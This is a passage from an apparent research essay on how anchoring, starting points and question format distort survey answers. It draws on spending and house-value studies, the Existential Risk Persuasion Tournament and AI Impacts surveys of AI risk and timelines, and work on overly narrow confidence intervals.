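Across all the starting points, making the first amount ten times as high multiplied average spending by about 1.7 and savings by about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, these are anchoring indices of about 0.24 and 0.10.

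The median answer on savings rose from $11,750 with a starting point of $1,000 to $24,670 with a starting point of $50,000, but was $19,490 with a starting point of $200,000. People may have ignored the $200,000 figure because it was so far from anything they owned.

The share of big spenders rose fivefold in the last column of the spending table, which is the most worrying result there for anyone who studies small risks. Simple mistakes could produce this result. Suppose 1% of people really spend $5,000 or more, and 5% of all answers to the first question are wrong. The share who say yes is then 0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 5%, or 5.9%. Both groups make mistakes at the same rate, but most of the mistakes are wrong yeses because 99 times as many people spend less than $5,000. If an AI survey starts at 1 in 2 and few experts believe the risk is that high, a few mistakes could multiply the number who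 seem to believe it.

Hurd and colleagues explain their results with a similar model, in which people compare the amount they have in mind with the amount in the question, with a random error each time. The errors were largest on the first question. In a published comment on the experiment, the economist James Smith called the result overwhelming but thought spending and savings were probably worst cases. The survey asked what the household spent on "everything" in the past month. Few people know that amount, and people look for clues when a question is vague. Experts on AI risk are at least as unsure of the answer, even if the question is precise.

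People were harder to influence when they had already given an answer. Hurd (1997, *Anchoring Effects in the HRS*) analysed an experiment on house values in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans then aged about 55 to 65. Interviewers started at $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000 with 7,387 people. Among those who did not handle the household's finances, raising the starting figure from $100,000 to $150,000 increased the median house value from about $92,000 to $100,000. There was no consistent effect among those who did.

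These people probably knew more about the house, but they had also stated its value earlier in the same interview and only had to remember it. Researchers could ask AI experts for a best guess before the bracketing starts. That might keep the researchers' first number from influencing the answers, but the experts could then anchor on their own guesses.

But *The Effect of Unfolding Brackets on the Quality of Wealth Data*, which examined the 1998 round of the same study, concluded that starting-point bias was not a major concern for those data. It found only a small positive relationship between starting points and average holdings, with many exceptions.

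### When a second price follows the first

Economists also use bracketing to find out what people would pay for things without a market price, such as cleaner water. They ask whether a person would pay a certain price and then follow up with a higher or lower one. Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, proposed a model in which the first price affects the second answer. After seeing the first price, the person replaces the value she had in mind with a mixture of the two:

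new value = (1 − *a*) × prior value + *a* × first price

The weight *a* ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the price to 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Herriges and Shogren estimated it at 0.36 (standard error 0.14) for people who used the water for recreation and found no such bias among local residents.

Suppose a woman would pay $50 for cleaner water and *a* is 0.36.

| First price | First answer | New value | Second price | Second answer | Resulting range |
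|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Yes | 0.64 × $50 + 0.36 × $20 = $39.20 | $40 | No | $20 to $40 |
| $100 | No | 0.64 × $50 + 0.36 × $100 = $68 | $60 | Yes | $60 to $100 |

The two ranges don't overlap, and neither contains $50. Her first answer is correct in both cases, because mixing moves her value towards the first price but never past it. If this model is right, a researcher can trust the first answer and should be suspicious of the later ones.

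In *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, Burone and Leitner (2025) measured how much the starting point affects the value people place on health. They asked 1,494 people in Spain how much of their monthly consumption they would give up for perfect health. They first proposed a cut of 12.5%, 25% or 50%, then asked a follow-up question, and finally had people name their own figure.

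Every group's answers showed whether people would give up more than 25%, and the share who would was 46% after the low start, 60% after the middle one and 69% after the high one. The figures they then named also rose with the first proposal, and Burone and Leitner estimated its weight at 0.29 to 0.43. The second proposal's estimated weight was not clearly different from zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. Earlier studies of environmental goods mostly found larger weights for the first price, up to 0.65.

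### Rising and falling series

Long before these surveys, psychologists used ladders to measure the faintest light a person can see. In a rising series, the flashes get brighter until the viewer reports seeing them. In a falling series, they get dimmer until the viewer no longer does. The threshold is the brightness at which the viewer reports seeing the flash half the time, and it should not depend on whether the series rises or falls.

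In *The Dependence of Frequencies of Seeing on Procedural Variables*, Cotton and Verplanck found that the starting point affects the measured threshold. Six students each spent six days in a darkroom, with a different procedure every day. A procedure that used only rising series gave a lower threshold than each of the other five, which included alternating series and several kinds of falling series. The other five did not differ significantly from one another. Alternating the direction therefore did not clearly produce a threshold halfway between rising and falling, though six students are too few to settle this.

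In the rising series, the students switched from "no" to "yes" at a lower brightness than with the other procedures. An expert who behaves the same way on a rising ladder will stop saying "surely too low" too soon, so her lower bound will be too low. She could also do the opposite and keep repeating the answer out of habit, as discussed in an earlier section.

Cotton and Verplanck suspected that what came after a series affected the answers within it. A series ended once the student had given the new answer three times in a row, and was followed by a pause or an easy flash. If the pause or flash was a small reward, the student would give the new answer more readily next time. Longer pauses should have strengthened the effect, but the results did not show this clearly. The idea is still relevant to surveys, because answering "not sure" brings a tired expert closer to the end of the ladder.

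### Four explanations

At least four mechanisms could explain these results, and they have different implications for a bracketing survey. The last column lists the implications for the two-sided ladder, where the interviewer asks "Are you sure this is too low?" and later "Are you sure this is too high?"

| Explanation | Where the effect should appear | Likely error on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment | Even when people know that the first number is random | Interval too wide |
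| Taking the number as a hint | When people think that the asker chose it for a reason | Interval too wide |
| A tendency to say yes | In the opposite direction when the question is reversed | Interval too narrow, because "yes" rules values out |
| Fatigue | Mostly late in a long survey | Interval too wide, if people say "not sure" to finish |

The weak effect of the $200,000 start suggests that people take the number as a hint, since they would learn little from an absurd one. *A Bayesian Examination of Information and Uncertainty in Contingent Valuation* models a quoted price as information that people use to update their beliefs, and its experiment fits the model. But some anchoring experiments have found effects even with openly random numbers, which hints can't explain. A researcher could test whether experts treat the starting point as a hint by telling some of them that a computer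 drew it at random. If their answers still depend on it, they are probably not just taking it as a hint.

Answers to the house-value questions show the tendency to say yes. Interviewers asked some people whether the value was "$100,000 or more" and others whether it was "less than $100,000 or more than $100,000". Hurd found that the share of people who placed the value below any given amount was about six percentage points lower with the first wording.

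Van Soest and Hurd think yes-saying can explain the errors at the first spending question. When the first question was about $2,000, 30% said they spent at least that much, compared with about 21% of people who could first name their own amount. Once they allowed for yes-saying, van Soest and Hurd found no evidence of anchoring at the first question.

In the same data, however, 57% of people who started at $500 ended up below $1,000, compared with about 49% of those who could first name an amount. Yes-saying alone can't explain this difference, because extra yeses would have raised the $500 group's amounts. People may say yes too often to the first question and then mix its amount into their later answers, as Herriges and Shogren's model assumes.

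Chien, Huang and Shaw (2005) found nearly the reverse in Taiwan, where a survey on the health benefits of cleaner air showed strong anchoring but no significant yes-saying (*A general model of starting point bias in double-bounded dichotomous contingent valuation*). According to *Heterogeneous anchoring and the shift effect in iterative valuation questions*, the two are easy to confuse, because if some people anchor more than others and the analyst assumes everyone anchors equally, the difference can look like yes-saying.

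Fatigue is the least supported explanation here. In the spending survey, errors shrank after the first question, whereas fatigue should have made them grow. But the brackets took only a few questions, so this is weak evidence about an AI expert answering her sixtieth question.

### Experts and novices

People with more education or experience often anchor less. In *It's education, not gender*, Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017) asked people what wage they would want for a task and found more anchoring among those with less education and less work experience. In the Spanish experiment, starting high rather than in the middle raised answers by 16 percentage points among people who had no degree and couldn't clearly imagine the choice. The increase was about 12 points smaller for graduates and about nine points smaller for people who could clearly imagine the choice.

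That protection may not be reliable. Neither group was significantly less affected by the low start. Burone and Leitner also tested many other characteristics, so one or two differences could have appeared by chance. In their second model, education made no significant difference. Hurd and colleagues cite earlier work that found large anchoring effects among experts too.

Knowing the answer probably limits the effect of the starting point more than expertise in the field does. The people in charge of the household's finances could recall a figure for the house, but AI researchers have no such figure to recall for the risk of catastrophe. None of these experiments tested AI researchers.

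### From amounts to probabilities

The surveys in this section asked people for amounts of money, the Delft study measured preferences, and the darkroom experiment measured eyesight. None of them asked for the probability of an event, and they looked for a single amount or threshold rather than two bounds around the range where a person is unsure.

Applying Herriges and Shogren's model to probabilities requires a further assumption about the scale. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 1% and gives the first value a weight of 0.36, an estimate taken from the water survey.

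| How she mixes the two values | After starting at 0.1% | After starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| In percentage points | 0.68% | 18.6% |
| In log-odds | 0.44% | 5.0% |

If she thinks in percentage points, the low start does little harm, but the high start makes her answer almost 19 times as large as the risk she believes in. If she thinks in log-odds, the low start roughly halves her answer and the high start multiplies it by five. Either way, two experts with the same belief but different starting points could give answers that differ by a factor of more than ten. The real difference may be smaller, because an expert who believes the risk is 1% may dismiss 50% as absurd, much as people seem to have dismissed the $200,000.

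## How question format has moved forecasts about AI

Researchers in those experiments varied a number that people saw before answering, but in surveys about AI they have mostly varied the form of the answer, asking for odds instead of a percentage, or a year instead of a probability. Some of the resulting gaps are far larger than those in the rent and spending experiments.

### 5%, or 1 in 15 million

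The largest gap comes from a public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, estimate the chances of global disasters and try to persuade each other. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert saw a 20% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster saw a 9% chance. (The two groups have done about equally well on 38 nearer questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.)

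The institute also asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, the extinction questions. Their medians fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that his first thought was that they could have just asked random people on the internet.

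The institute then asked the same people a different question. It showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn one day becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 by filling in the X in "1-in-X", and to do the same for extinction caused by AI.

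| Who answered | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Same graduates, in odds after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' median estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, or almost six units in base-10 log-odds, which is about the distance between 1 in 2 and 1 in a million. Taken at face value, the new answers imply that a person is 50 times as likely to die from lightning as humanity is to die out this century.

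The institute's public survey also asked in which year humanity would die out, and the median answer was 2500. If extinction has a 50% chance of happening by then and the risk is the same every year, the chance by 2100 is about 11%, roughly comparable to the graduates' 5%. By the same calculation, a risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100 would mean that the chance of extinction doesn't reach 50% for about 800 million years.

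AI's share of the risk barely changed, however. The median extinction risk from AI was two fifths of the median total extinction risk when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals think, but people's views of how AI compares with other dangers may be more stable than their estimates of how large each danger is.

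### Two changes at once

Between the two surveys, the institute added the examples and replaced percentages with odds. It therefore tested only two of the four combinations needed to separate the effects of these changes.

| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percentages | 2% | Not asked |
| Answer as 1 in X | Not asked | 1 in 30 million |

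Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the examples or the odds format mattered more. One blamed the examples, since a list with several very rare events gives people very low numbers to anchor on. Another expected the odds format to lower estimates even with hardly any examples, because people see odds in lotteries, where the chance is one in millions, and percentages in elections, where the chance is usually between 5% and 95%. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low, but the same chance written as 1 in 1,000 feels high. Someone who only wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" could therefore give very different numbers in the two formats.

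The answer box could also matter. A person who believes the risk is 1 in 30 million can type 30,000,000 after "1 in", but to answer as a percentage they would have to work out that it is 0.0000033%. The graduates were also answering for the second time, so some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first numbers were too high.

A later experiment suggests that the examples were at least partly responsible for the public's answers. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list and asked the public again, several people chose the lowest number they were shown. Karger isn't sure whether these people have no feel for small probabilities or were using the lowest number available to say that the risk is tiny.

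One reader proposed an experiment to help fill the empty cells. Some people would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Others would see odds for common events only, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

### Would experts move as far?

Critics suspect that the tournament's experts were similarly influenced in the other direction. Participants received background material that included earlier forecasts, mostly near 5%, and gave their own answers in percentages. The experts' 3% for AI could partly reflect those forecasts and the percentage scale.

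A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, replied in the same discussion that the format probably affected the tournament less than the public survey. Most of the experts already had considered views on the subject, so the question could influence them less. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and should be less easily confused by a switch from percentages to odds. The staff member admitted that the size of the effect on the public had surprised the institute.

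The critic accepted that the effect would be smaller than six orders of magnitude but pointed out that it could still be large. For example, if asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by four orders of magnitude and the superforecasters' by three, the experts would become the less worried group. Their median for AI would fall from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

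The superforecasters ended up at less than a tenth of 5%, which is some evidence that the background material didn't pull their answers strongly. Nobody knows what they would have said without it, though. In a survey of AI researchers discussed below, those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. The survey team takes this as a sign that further examples wouldn't make the numbers radically lower.

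Even an expert with a settled view may have taken the number from somewhere else. Karger remembers an expert in the tournament who based forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Ord puts existential risk from AI at 10%. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement pays a lot of attention to such risks and to published estimates of them. The staff member's argument is reasonable, but it needs to be tested in an experiment. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the examples and odds on experts or superforecasters.

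### Practising on risks with known answers

The tournament could not show which format gives better answers, because nobody knows the true risk of extinction. The institute has therefore turned to small probabilities that people can check. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes two opposite errors that make this hard. People mostly treat a tiny probability as zero, but they give it too much weight once a researcher asks them to think about it. If so, a survey on extinction could raise people's estimates of the risk just by asking for them.

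Morris also explains that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a cautious government might have to treat the second forecast as if it were the first and prepare for a risk a thousand times larger. The institute planned to test skilled forecasters on such distinctions, partly in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer.

By September 2024, an experiment led by the researcher Pavel Atanasov had some early results. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some ways of asking about small probabilities were producing more accurate forecasts than others. The experiment had forecasts from only a few hundred people by then, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up.

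During the interview, Karger tried the idea on Rodriguez by asking the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Karger gave the answer as roughly 1 in 50,000. One guess proves very little, but here the example of a rare event made the estimate higher and more accurate, so examples don't have to lower every answer, even though they seemed to lower answers in the public survey.

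Success with questions about sting deaths would not automatically carry over to AI, because forecasters can use yearly counts of sting deaths but have no such record for extinction. Karger suggests working up to AI in steps, for instance by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning in 50 years' time. Forecasters could start from existing records of lightning deaths but would also have to allow for new technology.

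### 17 years or 34

AI researchers have taken part in a randomised experiment on question format, though the questions were about dates rather than risks. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third survey, which was answered by 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited.

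The main question was when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to give probabilities for fixed dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and the other half to give dates for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

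The average curve reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057, when the question fixed the years, and after 17 years, in 2040, when it fixed the probabilities. So the average forecast for such machines within 20 years was below 50% in the first group and above 50% in the second.

The 17-year gap between the two formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. Asking about fixed years had also produced later dates in the earlier surveys, so the gap wasn't a fluke. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Their headline date of 2047 therefore falls between the forecasts of two groups that disagreed, and giving one format more weight would have moved it by years.

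They don't explain the gap. One possible cause is that the fixed years, which only one group sees, work as a hint. A person who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that the interesting part of the answer lies in that range and spread the probability across it.

A change in wording made an even bigger difference. Another 774 answers concerned the date by which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for all tasks, although the two dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. These participants had first answered a series of questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues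 also mention other possible causes. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some people may have pictured companies replacing their workers, although the question was about what would be feasible.

### Four questions about extinction

The same survey included four differently worded questions about the worst outcomes. Each participant answered the first question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

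| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Divide 100% among outcomes of advanced AI; share for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9.0% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, and all four do show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. But the last question got a higher mean answer than the second, when it should have got a lower one. It describes a narrower event, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The difference between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey found the same order. Perhaps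 respondents find a specific story about how things go wrong easier to imagine than "AI advances".

The first question had the lowest mean of the four, although its wording should have raised the answer. It asked people to assume that machines better than humans at every task will exist, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. The mean may be low because people had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, so giving more to "extremely bad" meant giving less to other outcomes. In the other three questions, they could give a probability without considering the alternatives.

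These effects are more relevant to a risk survey than the graduates' answers because they come from AI researchers estimating probabilities. They are also far smaller, with means that differ by a factor of about two, compared with several hundred thousand for the graduates. However, all four questions used percentages and none included examples of rare events, so the researchers never saw the change in format that shifted the graduates' answers.

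### What a round 5% can stand for

Three of the four medians are exactly 5%, although the means range from 9% to 16%. Many people give round numbers, and when answers cluster on a few values, the median tends to stay at one of them. Suppose 30% of people answer below 5%, 40% answer exactly 5% and 30% answer above it. Even if 19 of every 100 people moved from the low group to the high group, the median would still be 5%.

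Experts round their probabilities, so an unchanged median is weak evidence of unchanged opinion. In all three AI Impacts surveys, the median chance of explosive technological progress after human-level machines was 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. Members of the public also round. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a study of 395 Americans, found median chances of extinction of 1%, 5% and 20% over the next 50, 100 and 500 years, and that respondents were fairly confident in these answers.

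Heaping can also make a group's median look more precise than it is. If many forecasters round to the same value, another sample of forecasters would probably have nearly the same median, however unsure each of them was. A reader of the tournament results noticed that the 95% confidence intervals for the median extinction risks were quite narrow, with upper ends two to five times the lower ends. Another reader pointed out that these intervals cover only uncertainty about the median, not each forecaster's own uncertainty.

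A round number can reveal little about what a forecaster believes, and the graduates are the clearest case. Their medians went from 5% to 1 in 15 million without any new information about extinction, so for many of them the first number can't have ruled out much. Karger thinks that people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it causes human extinction at perhaps 15%. She may have meant only that the chance was small but not zero.

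An answer of 50% has a similar problem, because people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Karger expects that the best guess at a random New Yorker's forecast on a complex topic would be 50%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public, and also split them between fixed dates and fixed probabilities. To prevent this confusion, its instructions stated that 50% means equally likely to happen or not, and that 0% means certain not to happen. That is a sensible precaution, but researchers still can't tell whether someone who answered 50% followed the instructions. When Grace and colleagues asked how much AI progress would have been lost if inputs such as funding had been halved, they got far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected a misunderstanding.

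In a geopolitical tournament with 764,448 forecasts, rounding the forecasts made them less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information. But those questions were about near-term events, and the forecasters learned how accurate they had been. For AI extinction, it is safer to follow up an answer of 5% with a question such as "Is 1 in 1,000 surely too low?" Someone who can't rule out 1 in 1,000 has a much wider range than 5% suggests.

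### From 0.1% to 25%

Rounding and question format affect answers that are already spread over orders of magnitude. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for AI-caused extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the answers to the general extinction question spanned 19 percentage points, which is consistent with a range of about 1% to 20%, given the median of 5%.

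The AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament still disagreed after months of debate. The experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points but shrank only from 1.10 to 0.91 in log-odds. Karger doesn't put much weight on this change, since news during those months may have affected participants and many experts dropped out.

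The choice of question can also create or hide a disagreement. The concerned and sceptical groups, 22 people in all, gave probabilities of 25% and 0.1% for the period up to 2100. The institute then asked them about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The 250-fold difference almost disappeared because the sceptics mostly expected the danger to come later.

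Recent estimates differ just as much, and few of them answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, with an expert panel's estimates of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 and 0.3% by 2030. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Respondents in a study covered by International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) put the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years at 20%. That is almost 70 times the panel's figure for 2030, but the study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than the tournament's, which was the death of a tenth of humanity.

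Wording also matters in policy questions, which don't ask for probabilities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers may well have become more worried in those three years, but the two surveys asked different questions, so comparing these figures doesn't show by how much.

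### The missing bracketing experiment

In all these studies, people filled in a number or a year. No study gave them a randomly varied first value and asked whether their own was higher or lower. Morris lists a method of this kind among those the institute might try. Participants would see a familiar risk, such as being struck by lightning, and say whether their estimate was higher or lower. A reader suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, for example between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down, which is close to a ladder with widely spaced rungs.

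The graduates' answers suggest that a ladder like the 13-rung one described earlier could produce bounds that are too low. That ladder expresses most risks as fractions, and an expert sees 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 3,000 before any larger value, so it combines the odds format with a list of small numbers, much as the institute's second question did. If some experts pick the lowest number available, as several members of the public did, they will say "not sure" at the first rung. The interviewer will then go on to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and may record an extremely low bound from someone who only meant "very unlikely". Asking experts for the main reason behind each bound should reveal some of these cases.

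Percentages would not make the ladder neutral either, since they may have kept the graduates' first answers high. A direct test would use the same rungs in both formats, so that one expert sees 0.1% where another sees 1 in 1,000. Zhu and colleagues used a suitable design, in which participants answered two sets of six questions in the first of five forecasting surveys and again in the last, with the format switched. AI experts could likewise go through the ladder twice, some weeks apart, with the two formats in random order. If their lower bounds were a hundred times lower with fractions than with percentages, a lower bound from either ladder alone would not be safe to use in a policy debate.

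## Why ranges come out too narrow and what widens them

Most ranges that people give for unknown quantities are much too narrow. The wording of a question and the starting point affect where an expert's range lies and can affect how wide it is.

### Counting hits

Researchers check calibration by measuring a person's hit rate, the share of their ranges that contain the true value. For 80% ranges, a hit rate below 80% means the ranges are too narrow, which is called overprecision, and a hit rate above 80% means they are too wide.

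Judging an expert's calibration takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives 20 ranges at 80% confidence should get 16 hits on average, but luck could easily produce anything from 13 to 19. A hit rate of 65% on 20 questions is therefore only weak evidence about one expert's calibration.

When groups of people give ranges, the ranges miss the truth too often for bad luck to explain. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which students' 98% ranges missed the truth 42% of the time instead of 2%. Yaniv and Foster then asked 43 people for 95% ranges on general-knowledge questions, and the ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the typical participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide.

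In *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008), experts' 90% ranges contained the true answer only slightly more often than novices' ranges did. The researchers asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals 40 questions. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group served as the experts on one half and the novices on the other. When the answer was a percentage, the experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. For quantities, such as the number of undergraduates, the rates were 43% and 36%.

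The experts did know more, and on the percentage questions the middles of their ranges were closer to the truth. But their ranges were also narrower, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Other students who tried to predict these results expected the experts to reach 75%. Readers of an AI survey may well make the same mistake and trust a range because an expert gave it.

### One bound at a time

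Instead of asking for one 80% range, a researcher can ask for two separate values, one that the truth has a 10% chance of falling below and one that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. The two requests are logically equivalent, but Soll and Klayman got different results when they compared them in 2004. According to *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, the truth fell within the single ranges 39% of the time and between the separate bounds 57% of the time.

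That is a big improvement, though still far short of 80%. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, relay the usual explanation that people search their memory twice and find more varied evidence. Teigen and Jørgensen went further by asking some people only for a lower bound and others only for an upper bound. Combining these bounds gave wider ranges than those from people who gave both.

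The model question about driverless cars already asks for the early and late years separately. With the two-sided ladder, experts also settle one bound before starting on the other.

### Judging a range instead of producing one

Suppose a woman has to give a range for the population of Burma. According to *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003), she recalls a few other Asian countries and uses the spread of their populations as her range. If she recalls three and treats the smallest and largest as certain limits, she will be wrong half the time, because Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four countries and lies outside her limits if it ranks first or fourth. Even with seven recalled countries, it lies outside a quarter of the time. Her range is too narrow because she treats a few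 cases as if they showed the full spread, even though she remembers those cases correctly.

Relying on the same few cases leads to less overconfidence when somebody else supplies the range. If a person is asked how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, she can check what share of the countries she recalls have populations in that range. If one in four does, she says 25%. Her answer is rough, but over many questions such answers are not much too high on average.

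Hansson and colleagues tested this on 40 students. Half produced ranges for national populations at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. The other half saw those ranges and estimated the probability that each contained the true population. The second group's estimates exceeded the actual share of correct ranges by only about 10 percentage points, a significantly smaller gap than the first group's. When the second group later produced their own ranges for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the first. In both experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), judging ranges instead of producing them almost eliminated the overconfidence.

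An expert who judges a range she has just produced may not benefit, because she will probably recall the same cases. Hansson and colleagues note that the advantage would disappear if both groups recalled exactly the same countries. An interviewer could therefore have experts judge each other's ranges, or have each expert judge her own range some weeks later, mixed in with others.

For a milestone date, a computer can show a range, and the expert gives the chance that the date falls inside it. The computer then widens or narrows the range until the expert says 80%. The first range shown is a starting point, so it has all the problems of starting points described earlier.

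### Stating the confidence last

The four-step question lets the expert choose the confidence level. She gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, and then says how sure she is that her range contains the truth. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, used it with 79 specialists, who predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. The hit rate for 80% ranges was 68%. (Researchers can rescale ranges with different confidence levels to a common one, as a later section explains.)

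This is better than in most earlier studies, but those used different participants and questions. Two of the three studies also allowed a comparison between the four-step question and a three-step question that fixes the confidence level in advance. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the advantage could be large or close to zero.

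Members of the public have done almost as well as these specialists. In three online experiments, 550 Americans and Canadians answered the same four questions about various percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Their average confidence ranged from 71% to 77% across experiments and question types. After rescaling the ranges to 80% confidence, the hit rates were 65%, 67% and 62%, so these people were still overprecise even though they chose their own confidence level.

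The confidence level a survey asks for also matters. Budescu and Du found in 2007 that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. If the same is true of AI experts, their 90% ranges will be less well calibrated than their 70% ranges.

### Does the best guess pull the bounds inwards?

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend asking for the lowest and highest values before the best guess, because they expect this order to make experts think about extreme cases and keep them from anchoring on their best guess. IDEA is a procedure in which experts investigate a question, discuss it and estimate twice, before an analyst combines their answers.

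The three online experiments tested that advice by asking some people for the best guess first and others for it last. The order made no significant difference to the width of the ranges, the stated confidence or the hit rate in any of the three. It also had little effect on the accuracy of the best guesses. The difference was significant in only one of nine tests, although pooling all the data gave a small advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations for asking about the bounds first. Of the 1,312 people recruited, more than half were dropped, many of them for failing attention checks or giving impossible answers, so these results describe fairly careful members of the public rather than experts.

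*Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, 2011) found that people gave wider ranges when they stated a best guess first. The study asked 307 psychology students trivia questions, half of them about Australian football. Stating a best guess first raised the average width from 11% to 18% of the true answer among students who knew little about football, and from 4% to 7% among those who knew more. If anchoring on the best guess made ranges narrow, stating it first should have had the opposite effect.

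Bruza and colleagues think naming a best guess first widens ranges because people prefer round numbers. Someone who thinks in hundreds might give a range of 100 to 200. If she has to name a best guess first, she says 100 and then needs other round numbers on either side, so her range becomes 0 to 200. They expected this to affect novices more than experts, who give more exact figures. A standard test found no such difference, but a test they built for the purpose did. The figures above don't show which group was affected more, because the novices' ranges grew by more in absolute terms but the experts' grew by a larger factor.

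Bruza and colleagues list five other studies in which a best guess led to wider ranges, among them *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), and two that support anchoring on the best guess. Anchoring may narrow ranges in some settings, but it can't be the main reason they are too narrow. These results also weaken the prediction that working outwards from a best guess gives a narrower interval than working inwards, although nobody in these experiments used a ladder.

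### Filling in the whole scale

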